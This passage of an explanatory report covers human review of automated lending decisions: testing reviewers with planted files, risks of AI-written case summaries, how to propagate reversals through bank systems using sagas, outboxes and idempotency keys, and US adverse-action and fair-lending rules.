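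A lender could add made-up applications to the review queue, each containing an error that a careful analyst should find. For example, the software might have read a monthly salary as an annual one, or the credit report might include a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name. The lender should tell analysts that it uses such tests, but not which applications are tests.

Some test files need correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Including both correct and wrong recommendations also lets the bank estimate how often reviewers correct a wrong one (r) and how often they overturn a correct one (f). It needs both figures to decide which cases to review. The estimate of r will probably be too high, because invented errors are usually more obvious than real ones.

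The tests measure a team more reliably than they rank individuals. Suppose each of six analysts gets eight test files with incorrect recommendations in a month and catches six, or 75%. For one analyst, the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 93%, so her result could easily be luck. For all 48 files together, the interval is about 61% to 85%. Reviewing those files at 20 minutes each takes 16 hours, or roughly 2% of the team's monthly time. Test files with correct recommendations take additional time.

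The bank must also keep test applications out of its other systems. A fictional applicant should not trigger a credit check, letter or payment, or appear in the data the bank uses to retrain the model.

### When software writes the case summary

Language models can now summarize a long file for the reviewer. This saves time, but the reviewer may then see only the system's account of the case. If the summary includes the halving of the applicant's income but omits the employer's letter, the reviewer can read it carefully and still confirm the wrong decision. The danger is greater if the same model also makes the recommendation, because any error in its reading of the file will probably appear in both the summary and the recommendation.

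The FSB's draft describes an insurer that already works in a similar way. Sales staff email underwriters about 4,000 enquiries a month for preliminary assessments of clients, which help them narrow the choice of insurers before a formal application. AI now drafts each assessment, and underwriters review it. The FSB says turnaround fell from one working day for simple cases, and two or three for complex ones, to about 45 seconds.

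No one could check a complex client's details properly in 45 seconds, so the figure presumably covers only the drafting. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 4,000 drafts need 1,000 hours a month, about the full-time work of seven underwriters. A firm that expects the new system to save most of that labour will be tempted to accept a quick glance. The FSB gives no figures on how many errors the underwriters catch, which would be the best evidence that their review is worth having. Its draft warns elsewhere that AI models can generate plausible but incorrect output.

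A summary is safer if each statement links to the page it came from and the software lists any documents it did not use. The bank can also have the summary written before the model makes a recommendation, so that the recommendation can't bias the summary. For a decline, the analyst should still open the main documents herself. Colorado's law will require a reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, and a summary is not primary evidence.

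Spot checks on summaries are useful but limited. Suppose the software leaves an important fact out of 2% of the 120 summaries it writes each day, or about 48 a month. A colleague who compares six summaries a day with the full files will find an omission about once every eight working days. That is enough to alert the bank to a problem, but most of the affected applicants will already have received their decisions.

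Reviewers can still use summaries. A tired analyst with 80 pages to read may miss the employer's letter too, and a good summary would point her to it. The bank can compare the two methods by giving the same test files to some analysts with summaries and to others without.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

Some financial regulators doubt that human review can remain a main safeguard. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives considered it more important to retain overall accountability. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to check every action by an AI agent (software that carries out a series of actions on its own) was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden was discussing agents in trading and payments.

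Firms had raised similar doubts. The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting what AI systems do overall. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of industry and university experts, one of whom warned that errors may become hard to detect as firms use more AI. They suggested that firms may need to monitor a system's individual parts in real time, rather than its outputs. These are the participants' views, not the Bank's policy.

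The sceptics have a good case where software acts quickly or in many steps. The FSB's draft notes that an agent can make a mistake in any of hundreds of intermediate steps, so a person who approves the final result may never see what went wrong. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also supports the sceptics. Its reviewers failed to remove the software's gender bias, which a simple comparison of men's and women's success rates would have revealed.

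Making an executive accountable for a model and checking its aggregate results do little for a person the bank wrongly refuses. Suppose a bank declines 400 people a day and is right 97% of the time. Its monthly report may look excellent, but it wrongly turns away 12 people every day. The executive has a reason to improve the model, but the improvement may come months after an applicant needed the loan. The EDPS makes a similar objection to checking only a sample of decisions, because errors outside the sample may go unnoticed and leave the people affected with no immediate way to get them corrected.

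This is a reason to send reviewers the decisions most likely to be wrong and to offer everyone else a proper appeal, but it doesn't show that a person should approve every decision. Loan applications are also easier to review than the trades and payments Breeden had in mind, because many applicants can wait a day for an answer and have evidence that the software didn't have.

The FSB's draft allows for both approaches. It lists customers' appeals against AI-assisted loan refusals as a form of human oversight, alongside monitoring and shutdown controls. For agents that handle customers' money, it suggests human approval above a set transaction value. The final report, released in October, recommends 12 practices for financial firms (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

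## Carrying a reversal through the systems that already acted

When a reviewer reverses a decision, the bank also has to correct what other systems did because of it. Suppose a bank's software reviews overdraft limits every night. On 3 March it cuts a customer's limit from $2,000 to $500 because it doesn't recognise the salary from her new employer. Five systems act on the cut:

- The account system lowers the limit.
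- The card system lowers the amount of cash she can withdraw.
- The billing system charges her $30 on 5 March and another $30 on 12 March for going over the limit.
- A data feed sends the new limit to another company, which runs a budgeting app she uses.
- The letter system sends her a notice.

On 17 March an analyst reads her employment contract and concludes that the limit should have stayed at $2,000.

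### What goes wrong if someone edits the decision

Changing the limit in the database from $500 to $2,000 erases the history. If the customer asks why the bank charged her on 5 March, staff will find a limit of $2,000 and no explanation for the charge. Accountants solved this problem long before computers. Gray notes in *The Transaction Concept* (1981) that they never alter the books, but mark the error and add a new entry to compensate for it. Early computer systems also kept old records intact, partly because writing a new tape was easier than changing an old one, but disks made it easy to overwrite records.

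The edit also changes only one copy of the limit. The other systems act when they receive a message, and editing a field doesn't send one. The app still shows $500, and the customer has still paid $60 in fees. An employee who notices the fees asks the billing system for a refund, but the screen freezes. She can't tell whether the request went through, so she sends it again and the bank pays $120. That night the software reviews the account, again fails to recognise the salary, and cuts the limit back to $500.

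Restoring an old value can also erase a legitimate change. Suppose the customer told the bank on 10 March that she never wants an overdraft above $1,500. Changing the limit back to $2,000 would ignore her request. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, give the example of a cancelled airline booking. The airline should subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the number from before the booking, because other passengers may have booked since.

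A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A single transaction across all the systems would prevent half-finished reversals, but it would work only when every system was available. Pritchett (2008), in *Base*, calculates that if two databases are each available 99.9% of the time, a transaction that needs both is available 99.8% of the time, which adds 43 minutes of downtime a month. With six systems (the decision database and the five that acted on it), availability falls to about 99.4%, or more than four hours of downtime a month. The company behind the budgeting app is also unlikely to let the bank lock its database, and a transaction can't undo the mailing of a letter. The bank therefore has to make the corrections one at a time, and needs a way to finish them if something interrupts the process.

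### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to stop long jobs, such as processing an insurance claim, from locking data that other jobs needed. They proposed splitting a long job into a series of small transactions, which they called a saga. Each transaction takes effect immediately and has a matching compensating transaction that can undo it later. If the steps are T1 to Tn and their compensations are C1, C2 and so on, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

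T1, T2, ..., Tn

or, if the job stops after step j,

T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

A compensating transaction reverses the practical effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the data exactly as it was. For example, if a customer tries to book three flights and the third is full, the system cancels the second booking and then the first. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with another that explains the problem, and stopping payment on a cheque that the bank has already printed. They also say there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile.

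In the overdraft case, the original job finished two weeks ago, so the reversal is a new saga whose steps are the compensating actions for the old one. If a step fails, the bank should keep retrying until every step is done, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery. Undoing the other steps would bring back the $500 limit. Retrying works only if each step can eventually succeed, so the bank also needs people to deal with any that can't.

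The order of the steps depends on the case. Here, the bank should restore the limit first, or the billing system might charge another fee before the other steps are finished. The letter should go last so that it describes what the bank has done. The refund and the updates to the card system and the app don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time.

The bank can make a reversal easier by preparing for it when it first acts. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, each step records which compensation would undo it and the details that compensation would need. When the billing system charges a fee, it could store the amount, the fee's reference number and the account to refund. Otherwise someone has to piece these details together months later, perhaps after the bank has replaced the billing system.

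### Which effects the bank can undo

The effects of a decision fall into three classes. An effect is erasable if the bank can remove it before anyone outside has seen it or relied on it. It is compensable if a later action can offset it, and irreversible if nothing the bank does will fully correct it. An effect can move from one class to another within hours.

| Effect of the lower limit | Before it happens | Afterwards |
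|---|---|---|
| Less credit available | Cancel the planned cut | Restore the limit from now on |
| $30 fee | Delete the pending charge | Refund it, which adds a line to her statement |
| Letter | Remove it from the print queue | Send a second letter |
| Update to the budgeting app | Remove it from the outgoing data | Send a correction, although she may have acted on the wrong figure |
| Refused rent payment | Let the payment through | Apologise and pay the landlord's late fee, although the rent was still late |

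Gray makes a similar distinction between actions that a system can undo and "real" actions that it can't, such as paying out cash from a machine. *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post about AI agents, recommends working out how reversible each action is before the software runs. A bank could do this for every action that follows from a decision, and carry out the hardest ones to undo last.

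A short hold before those actions can make many reversals cheaper. Suppose the bank cuts 1,000 limits a month and later has to reverse 40 of the cuts. It starts telling customers in its own app two days before a cut takes effect, and they or the bank's reviewers catch 20 of the 40 mistakes before then. If cancelling a planned cut costs $5 and a full reversal costs $90, the hold saves $1,700 a month. But the bank also has to offer the old limit for two more days to customers whose limits it was right to cut. If that costs an average of $1 for each of the 1,000 cuts, the bank comes out $700 a month ahead, but at $2 it loses $300.

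When an effect can't be reversed, the bank may have to apologise. Helland and Campbell (2009), in *Building on Quicksand*, argue that any system acting on incomplete information is guessing, and that every business sometimes has to apologise for its guesses. They suggest letting software handle the common kinds of apology and sending the rest to a person. A refunded fee could come with a standard letter, but a customer who lost a flat over a refused rent payment should hear from someone who can decide what the bank owes her.

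### The decision record and its two dates

Instead of changing the old decision, the bank adds a new one that supersedes it. The decision record for the overdraft would then contain both:

| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | $500 | $2,000 |
| Applies from | 3 March | 3 March |
| Recorded | 3 March, 02:10 | 17 March, 11:20 |
| Made by | Limit software, version 8 | Analyst with authority up to $5,000 |
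| Evidence | No salary found since January | Employment contract and payslip |
| Reason | Income not found | New income evidence |
| Replaces | The $2,000 limit set last year | Decision 1 |
| Protected until | Not protected | 17 June |

Most staff need to see only the current limit, which the software can work out from the record. *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026), from TigerBeetle, which makes a database for financial ledgers, argues that separating what a system stores from what it reports lets a firm fix mistakes without altering its history.

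Each decision needs two dates, the date it applies from and the date the bank recorded it. Fowler (2005), in *Temporal Patterns*, explains why with a payroll example. A firm pays an employee on 25 February at $100 a day. On 15 March it learns that his rate rose to $211 on 15 February. Based on what the firm knows now, his rate on 25 February was $211, but based on what it knew when it paid him, the rate was $100. The firm needs the new figure to work out what it owes him and the old one to explain the original payment to the tax authorities.

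The date from which the new decision applies also determines the refund. If the $2,000 limit applies from 3 March, both fees were wrong and the bank owes the customer $60. If she didn't start her new job until 10 March, the original cut may have been right. The new limit should then apply only from 10 March, so the bank owes her $30 for the second fee. If the form automatically fills in today's date, 17 March, she gets no refund. The analyst should therefore have to choose the date and give a reason for it.

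The software should set the recorded date itself and never let anyone change it. Fowler sees no reason to backdate it except fraud, because the other date covers every legitimate case. Systems may name the two dates differently. Training slides from the software company JUXT (2023) list several pairs, including "valid" and "transaction", and "effective" and "posting". Staff who connect two systems need to check which date is which, because mixing them up could produce the wrong refund.

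The record should contain a copy of the information the software used, not just a link to the customer's file, which may have changed since. The copy also helps when the mistake began at another firm. The CFPB found that Equifax had sent lenders inaccurate credit scores because of a coding error, and ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax fined $15 million over its handling of consumer disputes* reports that hundreds of thousands of people were affected. A lender that had stored each score and the date it arrived could search for the decisions that relied on a wrong one, which would be much harder if it had stored only "declined".

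### Saving the reversal and telling the other systems

When the analyst presses "reverse", the software first checks that she has authority to set a $2,000 limit. It should check this when it saves the decision, even if the screen hides the button from people without authority, because requests can also come from other programs.

The software then checks whether the case has changed since the reviewer opened it. Suppose she opened it at version 7, and a colleague recorded the customer's $1,500 request while she was reading the contract. The case is now at version 8, so the software doesn't save her decision and shows her the change. The same check stops an accidental double click from creating two reversals, because the first click changes the version number.

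If the bank saves the decision before notifying the other systems, a crash could prevent the messages from going out. If it sends the messages first, the save might fail, and the billing system would refund fees because of a decision that was never saved. The usual solution is an outbox, described in *Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025). The software saves the decision and the messages in one transaction, with the messages in a table in the same database. A separate program, the relay, then reads the table and sends the messages. In an example from arc42's *Transactional Outbox*, a shop's software crashes immediately after marking an order as paid. The message to the invoicing and shipping systems waits in the outbox and goes out when the software restarts.

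In outline, the process looks like this:

```
To reverse a decision:
    in one transaction:
        stop if the reviewer lacks authority for the new decision
        stop if the case has changed since the reviewer opened it
        add the new decision and mark it as replacing the old one
        for each system that acted on the old decision:
            put a message in the outbox, with a unique key
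        raise the case's version number by 1

In each downstream system, for each message:
    in one transaction:
        if the key is on the list of completed keys:
            return the earlier result
        otherwise:
            make the change
            add the key and the result to the list
```

The software needs a list of the systems that acted on the old decision. If the bank also used an outbox for the original cut, the messages it sent at the time provide most of that list. They won't identify a branch manager who copied the limit into a spreadsheet, or anyone who received it from the budgeting company.

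Gray describes an early proposal to track every later transaction that relied on a piece of data, so that a correction could reach them all, but the information needed to do this grew exponentially. It seems more practical for the bank to notify the systems it contacted directly, and to require each of them to forward the correction to anyone it had sent the original information.

Richardson warns that a programmer may forget to put a message in the outbox. The bank can reduce this risk by letting only one piece of software save decisions and having it create the messages automatically.

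### Making each change only once

If the relay crashes after sending the refund message but before recording that it did, it will send the message again when it restarts. The receiving systems therefore have to be idempotent, meaning that processing a message twice has the same effect as processing it once. *The Saga Pattern* requires this of every compensating action.

Setting a limit to $2,000 is idempotent, because doing it twice still leaves $2,000. Refunding $60 isn't, so the message needs an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every attempt, which might be "case 5512, decision 2, refund". When the billing system receives the message, it checks whether it has already processed a refund with that key. Pritchett describes using a table of completed transactions for a similar check. The billing system has to save the key and the refund in the same transaction, or a crash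 between the two steps could still lead to a second payment.

Banks used this idea long before computers. Helland and Campbell point out that a cheque number, together with the bank and account numbers, identifies a cheque wherever it goes, so a bank can recognise one that it has already processed. Payment companies such as Stripe, PayPal and Square now use keys in the same way. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out what the receiver should do:

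- If it has already finished the request, it returns the earlier result.
- If it is still working on the request, it reports a conflict.
- If the key is the same but the content is different, such as a refund of $90 instead of $60, it rejects the request.

The draft also lets receivers delete old keys. Suppose a payment company keeps keys for 24 hours and a refund gets stuck for three days. If the first attempt succeeded, a retry after three days will look like a new request and the customer will get a second refund. The bank therefore needs to know how long each company keeps its keys, and after that time it should check whether the refund went through before trying again.

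Some actions, such as printing a letter, can't be part of a database transaction. *The Transactions Concept*, a short summary of Gray's paper, says that a device acting on the physical world should record each action it completes and ignore any command to repeat it. The print shop's system could mark each letter as printed and skip it if the request comes again. A crash between printing and marking could still produce a second letter, which is a smaller problem than a second refund.

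Messages can also arrive out of order. If a delayed message about the original cut reaches the card system after the reversal, it could lower the cash allowance again. Pritchett's remedy is to give each update a timestamp or an increasing sequence number and ignore any update older than the latest one applied. In the card system, this stops decision 1 from overwriting decision 2. The same rule would be wrong for refunds, because a late refund message still represents money the bank owes. The billing system should process each refund once, regardless of the order in which the messages arrive.

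### Checking the result and closing the case

A system can report success and still have the wrong data. Before closing the case, the bank should check the data each system now holds against the decision. The account should have a $2,000 limit, the two fees and the refund should add up to zero, and the app company should have confirmed the new figure.

Money can seem to disappear between two steps. If the refund leaves the bank's fee income on 17 March and reaches the customer on 19 March, someone checking the books on 18 March could find $60 missing. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend giving money in transit its own place in the database, so the bank could keep the $60 in a "refunds on the way" account until it reaches the customer.

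A case should move only between certain states, and the software should refuse any other change:

| State | What it means | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| In review | A reviewer is examining the decision | Confirmed, Reversal saved |
| Confirmed | The original decision stands | In review, if new evidence arrives |
| Reversal saved | The new decision is on record and its messages are in the outbox | Correcting |
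| Correcting | The other systems are making their changes | Checking, Needs a person |
| Needs a person | A step has failed and more attempts won't help | Correcting, Checking, In review |
| Checking | The bank is comparing each system with the decision | Closed, Correcting, Needs a person |
| Closed | Every system matches, or a person has explained and accepted the difference | In review, if new evidence arrives |

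A case can't move directly from "Reversal saved" to "Closed", so nobody can close it just because the analyst has finished her part. If she notices a mistake in her reversal while the other systems are still making their changes, a supervisor can stop the remaining steps and send the case back for review. The reversal can't be deleted, so any new decision supersedes it and corrects whatever it has already changed.

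### When one of the five systems fails

Even reliable systems will leave some reversals unfinished. If each of the five steps succeeds on the first attempt 99% of the time, all five do so about 95% of the time. A bank with 40 reversals a month would need to retry about two of them.

Suppose the analyst saves the reversal at 11:20. A minute later, the account and card systems have made their changes, but the billing system hasn't responded to the refund request, so the bank doesn't know whether it has paid the refund. It resends the request after 1, 5 and 30 minutes, with the same key each time so that it won't pay twice if an earlier attempt succeeded.

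The update to the budgeting app doesn't depend on the refund, so it goes ahead. The letter waits because it will tell the customer that she has her money back. Meanwhile, she can see her new limit alongside the old fees. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that sagas have this drawback, because other people can see the results of individual steps before the whole job is finished. If she phones the bank, the call centre should be able to see that the limit is correct and the refund is on its way.

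At 11:57 the billing system finally responds, rejecting the refund because it exceeds the $50 limit on automatic refunds. Retrying won't help, so the case moves to "Needs a person" and a billing manager gets a task with the amount, the reason and a deadline. Garcia-Molina and Salem call this kind of manual repair "not an elegant solution, but it is a practical one". The wait doesn't hold up other customers, because the unfinished saga doesn't lock any data.

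The manager has to approve the waiting request instead of paying the $60 separately. If she pays separately and someone later raises the $50 limit, the bank's next automatic attempt will succeed and the customer will receive $120. If the billing system can't release the waiting request, the manager should cancel it before paying by hand, and record the manual payment under the original key.

She approves the request at 15:10. The billing system pays the refund, the letter goes out and the bank checks all five systems before closing the case. If she had been away until the following week, the bank should have written to the customer without waiting for her approval, perhaps the next day, to say that the limit was back to $2,000 and that a $60 refund would follow.

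The bank should also look at why the refund failed. Any customer with two $30 fees will hit the same $50 limit, so the bank could raise the limit for refunds that come from an approved reversal.

Backing out would make sense if the bank discovered that the reversal was wrong, or if a partly finished reversal was more dangerous than the original decision. For large amounts, it may be better to avoid the risk in advance. Helland and Campbell give the example of a bank that clears a cheque under $10,000 using the information it has at hand, but checks every copy of the account before clearing a larger one. A bank could similarly confirm that every system is ready before it starts a very large reversal.

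### Keeping the override in place

When the software reviews the account on the night of 17 March, it may still not recognise the salary. The bank could tell the nightly job to skip accounts with an override, but other programs might also change the limit, and each would need the same instruction. A safer design puts the rule in the one piece of software that saves decisions, so that no automated decision can replace a protected human one. The nightly job can still calculate a limit of $500, but the result is only a recommendation and the customer's limit doesn't change. Such a rule could have stopped Bank of America's fraud filter from undoing claims that its staff had already paid.

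The protection should apply to the decision rather than to details in the data that may change. Equifax's block on deleted debts relied on such details, and ConsumerAffairs reports that people had to dispute the same mistakes repeatedly. If the bank protected the customer's limit by setting the software to accept payments labelled "Acme Ltd", the protection would fail as soon as her employer changed the label to "Acme Limited".

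But an override shouldn't block every later change. The analyst decided that the customer had a salary, so the override should only stop the software from cutting the limit because it can't find a salary. The bank should still be able to act on a bankruptcy, and the customer should still be able to ask for a lower limit. If the software recommends a cut for a new reason, the case should go to a reviewer who can see the earlier decision and why the analyst made it.

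The protection also needs an end date, because the facts behind it can change. The customer might lose her new job in May, and a $2,000 overdraft could then leave her with a debt she can't repay. The analyst chooses 17 June because three months' salary should have reached the account by then, and the software should be able to detect the payments unaided. An override based on a six-month contract could last until the contract ends. A one-off correction needs no end date, so the refund of the March fees should be permanent.

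When the protection ends, the software should reassess the account using current information, rather than automatically returning the limit to $500. If the assessment supports the $2,000 limit, nothing changes for the customer. If it recommends a cut, a reviewer should look at the case. If the software still missed three months of salary payments that are plainly in the account, it has a fault that the bank needs to fix.

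A shorter protection period catches changes sooner but creates more work. With 40 reversals a month and three months of protection, about 120 overrides are in force at any time and 40 end each month. If the software's new decision matches the override in 30 of those, reviewers have 10 cases to examine, which takes about three hours at 20 minutes each. With one month of protection, the software would have less new information, and its decisions would probably conflict with the overrides more often. If the bank renewed the protection after every conflict, reviewers could end up examining the same customers' accounts every month. With a year of protection, about 480 overrides would be in force, some based on jobs that customers had left months before.

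## Reversing a lending decision

Suppose the woman on parental leave scores 185, just below the bank's referral band. The software declines her $12,000 loan without showing the file to anyone, so a reviewer can only reverse the decision afterwards.

### A decline overturned on day 9

The application is complete on day 0, and the software declines it the same day. On day 2 the bank mails a notice giving income and time in the job as the main reasons. The applicant phones on day 5 and sends her employer's letter confirming her return to work. On day 9 an analyst checks the letter with the employer, a second reviewer agrees, and they approve the loan. Other parts of the bank have treated her as declined for nine days, so they have several things to change.

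| Affected item | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Notice | Keeps the day 2 letter on file, since its reasons were true, and sends a new letter that replaces it |
| Offer | Creates an offer with a new date, price and expiry date |
| Credit report | Orders a new one if the day 0 report is past the bank's age limit |
| Identity and affordability | Runs any checks that the software skipped after the decline |
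| Regulatory data | For a mortgage, updates the outcome it reports under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act |
| Marketing | Takes her off the list of declined customers and cancels any emails meant for them |
| Later applications | Stops the old decline from counting against her next application |
| Funding | Keeps the loan out of any sale that requires an automated approval |

The checks that a declined application skipped are easy to miss when an analyst reverses the decision. To save money, a lender may verify identity only for applicants who pass the scoring step. If the analyst's approval goes straight to the payment system, the lender could send $12,000 to someone whose identity it never checked. An override should return the application to the point where the software stopped, so that it goes through all the remaining steps.

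The employer's letter shows only what she will earn when she returns to work in four months, not whether she can afford the loan until then. At 14.9% over five years, the loan costs about $285 a month. If her current pay leaves her $200 a month after living costs, she will be $340 short by the time she returns. The analyst could check that her savings cover this, or set a later date for the first payment. Getting this right at the start is important because, as the OCC notes, lenders seldom receive updated information about a borrower's income.

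A nine-day-old credit report is probably recent enough, but it can't show what the applicant did after the bank declined her. She may have borrowed the money elsewhere on day 6, and a second loan would double her payments. The analyst should ask whether she still wants the loan and whether she has taken on any new debt.

The bank's pricing table may have no interest rate for a score of 185, because the bank doesn't normally lend at that score. If analysts choose the rate themselves, similar customers could pay different prices. It is simpler to give the rate for the lowest passing scores to everyone approved on new evidence. The bank also needs a rule for which day's rate applies. If that rate rose to 15.4% on day 5, the new rate would cost her about $190 more over five years.

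Some investors buy only loans that the lender's automated system approved. If staff approve a loan that the system declined, the lender can keep it or sell it to an investor that accepts manual approvals. Staff must not change the automated result to "approved" to make the loan easier to sell, because that would mislead the buyer, who could make the lender buy the loan back.

### Withdrawing an approval

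Reversing an approval gets harder as the loan progresses. Suppose a man applies for an $8,000 loan, scores 230 and is automatically approved. An analyst then learns that his employer has closed.

| Stage | Can the bank still decline? |
|---|---|
| No offer yet | Yes |
| Offer sent but not accepted | Usually, unless the bank is bound to keep the offer open |
| Offer accepted, money not yet paid | Only if the contract or the law allows it, for example because a condition has failed or he gave false information |
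| Money paid | No. The bank can demand early repayment only where the contract and the law allow it |

Whether the bank can reverse an approval depends on the contract and local law. If the contract requires the borrower to be employed on the day of payment, the bank can probably refuse to pay if he isn't. If it has no such condition and he answered every question truthfully, the bank has to lend him the money even if an analyst now thinks the approval was a mistake. It would have been better to check his employment before making the offer.

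US law also restricts when lenders can withdraw prescreened offers, which they send to people they have selected using credit bureau data. The lender must generally honour the offer if the person still meets the criteria it used to select them.

Even a lawful withdrawal can do harm. If the man has already paid a deposit on a car, the bank should tell him by phone the same day, before he commits more money.

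### Writing an accurate notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. The Federal Reserve notes that both apply whether a person or a scoring system evaluates the application. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the main reasons or explains how to get them.

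The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, and mailing the letter counts as notification. The bank in the example therefore met the 30-day deadline on day 2.

The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

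Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons for a scored decision by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that average.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
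|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 52 | −22 | 55 | −25 |
| Time in job | 35 | 40 | −5 | 42 | −7 |
| Time at address | 30 | 34 | −4 | 41 | −11 |
| Renting or owning | 25 | 26 | −1 | 30 | −5 |
| Repayment history | 65 | 50 | +15 | 62 | +3 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | −17 | 230 | −45 |

Income comes first under both methods, but the next reason is time in the job under one and time at the address under the other. Either notice would be acceptable. The bank can also lawfully write just "income" without explaining how it affected the decision, but that is not very helpful to someone who could change the result with a letter from her employer. The bank should add a sentence about what evidence it will consider.

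When a person and a model both contribute, the source of the reasons depends on how the application failed:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was 185 and the software declined | The factors in the score |
| The score was 230, but an analyst declined because the employer had closed | The factors the analyst reviewed |
| The score was 194, in the referral band, and an analyst declined after reading the file | Both the score and the analyst's review |

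A letter system that always uses the model's top factors would therefore send a false notice to the man whose employer closed. The letter has to take its reasons from the analyst's form, and an analyst who declined him on a bad feeling would have no specific reason to enter there.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it. The CFPB warns that disclosing these factors doesn't replace giving the reasons for the lender's own decision. A person's credit score might be low because of old debts, while the lender declined her because of her income.

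If the analyst had examined the employer's letter on day 9 and confirmed the decline, it would have been less clear whether the bank needed to send a second notice. The commentary has no separate entry for reconsidered applications. Sending a second notice seems the cautious choice, because the first could not have included the analyst's reasons.

If the analyst offers $9,000 instead of $12,000, the bank is making a counteroffer. It can combine the counteroffer with an adverse action notice, and then needs no further notice if the applicant turns it down. If it sends the counteroffer alone, it has 90 days from the counteroffer to send an adverse action notice, but it doesn't have to keep the offer open that long.

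A bank doesn't have to send an adverse action notice to an applicant who expressly withdraws, but it must keep the records. This category applies only when the applicant decides to withdraw, so staff would be misusing it if they applied it to an offer the bank withdrew.

### Discrimination law in late 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a good business reason. Regulation B recognised both from 1977 until this year.

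The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April, removed disparate impact from the regulation. It took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB argues that ECOA's text contains no language about effects. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the act covers disparate impact, but lower courts have consistently held that it does, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026).

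The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to challenge the rule, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360 reported in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* that it was the second suit against the rule.

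Lenders still face disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Mortgage lenders are trying to stop New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025 (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

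The federal change probably matters less for overrides than for models. If an analyst phones one applicant to ask for an employer's letter but declines a similar applicant of another race without asking, that can be disparate treatment, which remains illegal. According to the new rule's commentary, disparate treatment could occur when a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion.

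Federal examiners may be less likely to find uneven overrides, however. Venable reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Uneven overrides rarely leave such evidence, because each file can contain a plausible reason for the override and the pattern appears only when someone compares many files.

Regulation B also bars a lender from assuming that someone will have a reduced or interrupted income because she is raising children. The analyst can ask the woman on parental leave when she will return to work and check the answer, but can't decline her on the theory that many mothers stay at home longer than they planned.

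### How overrides can discriminate

A bank has to test the two directions separately because they can hide each other. The 120 low-side and 300 high-side overrides in the earlier example might divide between two groups as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Approved anyway | 96 (4.0%) | 24 (1.5%) |
| At or above the cut-off | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Declined anyway | 190 (4.3%) | 110 (6.9%) |
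| All overrides | 286 (4.2%) | 134 (4.2%) |

Both groups had the same combined override rate, but members of group B were less than half as likely to get a helpful override and about 1.6 times as likely to get a harmful one. These gaps may have different causes, as analysts may be helping some low scorers find evidence while checking some high scorers more suspiciously.

These figures don't prove discrimination, since fewer people in group B may have had good evidence. The bank should compare files with similar scores and evidence, and check which applicants the analysts asked for more evidence. Deadlines can create the same problem. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender that receives requested information late may either process the application or require a new one. If an analyst accepts late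 letters only from applicants she finds sympathetic, she gives them a second chance that others don't get.

The evidence rules can also exclude people. A self-employed applicant has no employer to write a letter, so the bank should consider accepting signed contracts or invoices.

### How lenders' fairness programmes work

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at a lender subject to anti-discrimination laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The study is about models and has no findings on overrides, but it suggests why a programme built around models could miss overrides.

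The teams first check whether a model's inputs could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. For the riskiest models, they also compare results between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In the example, the model alone would approve 50% of group B and 64.7% of group A, for a ratio of 0.77. The overrides lower those rates to 47.3% and 63.3%, and the ratio to 0.75. A bank that tested only the model would miss the drop caused by the overrides.

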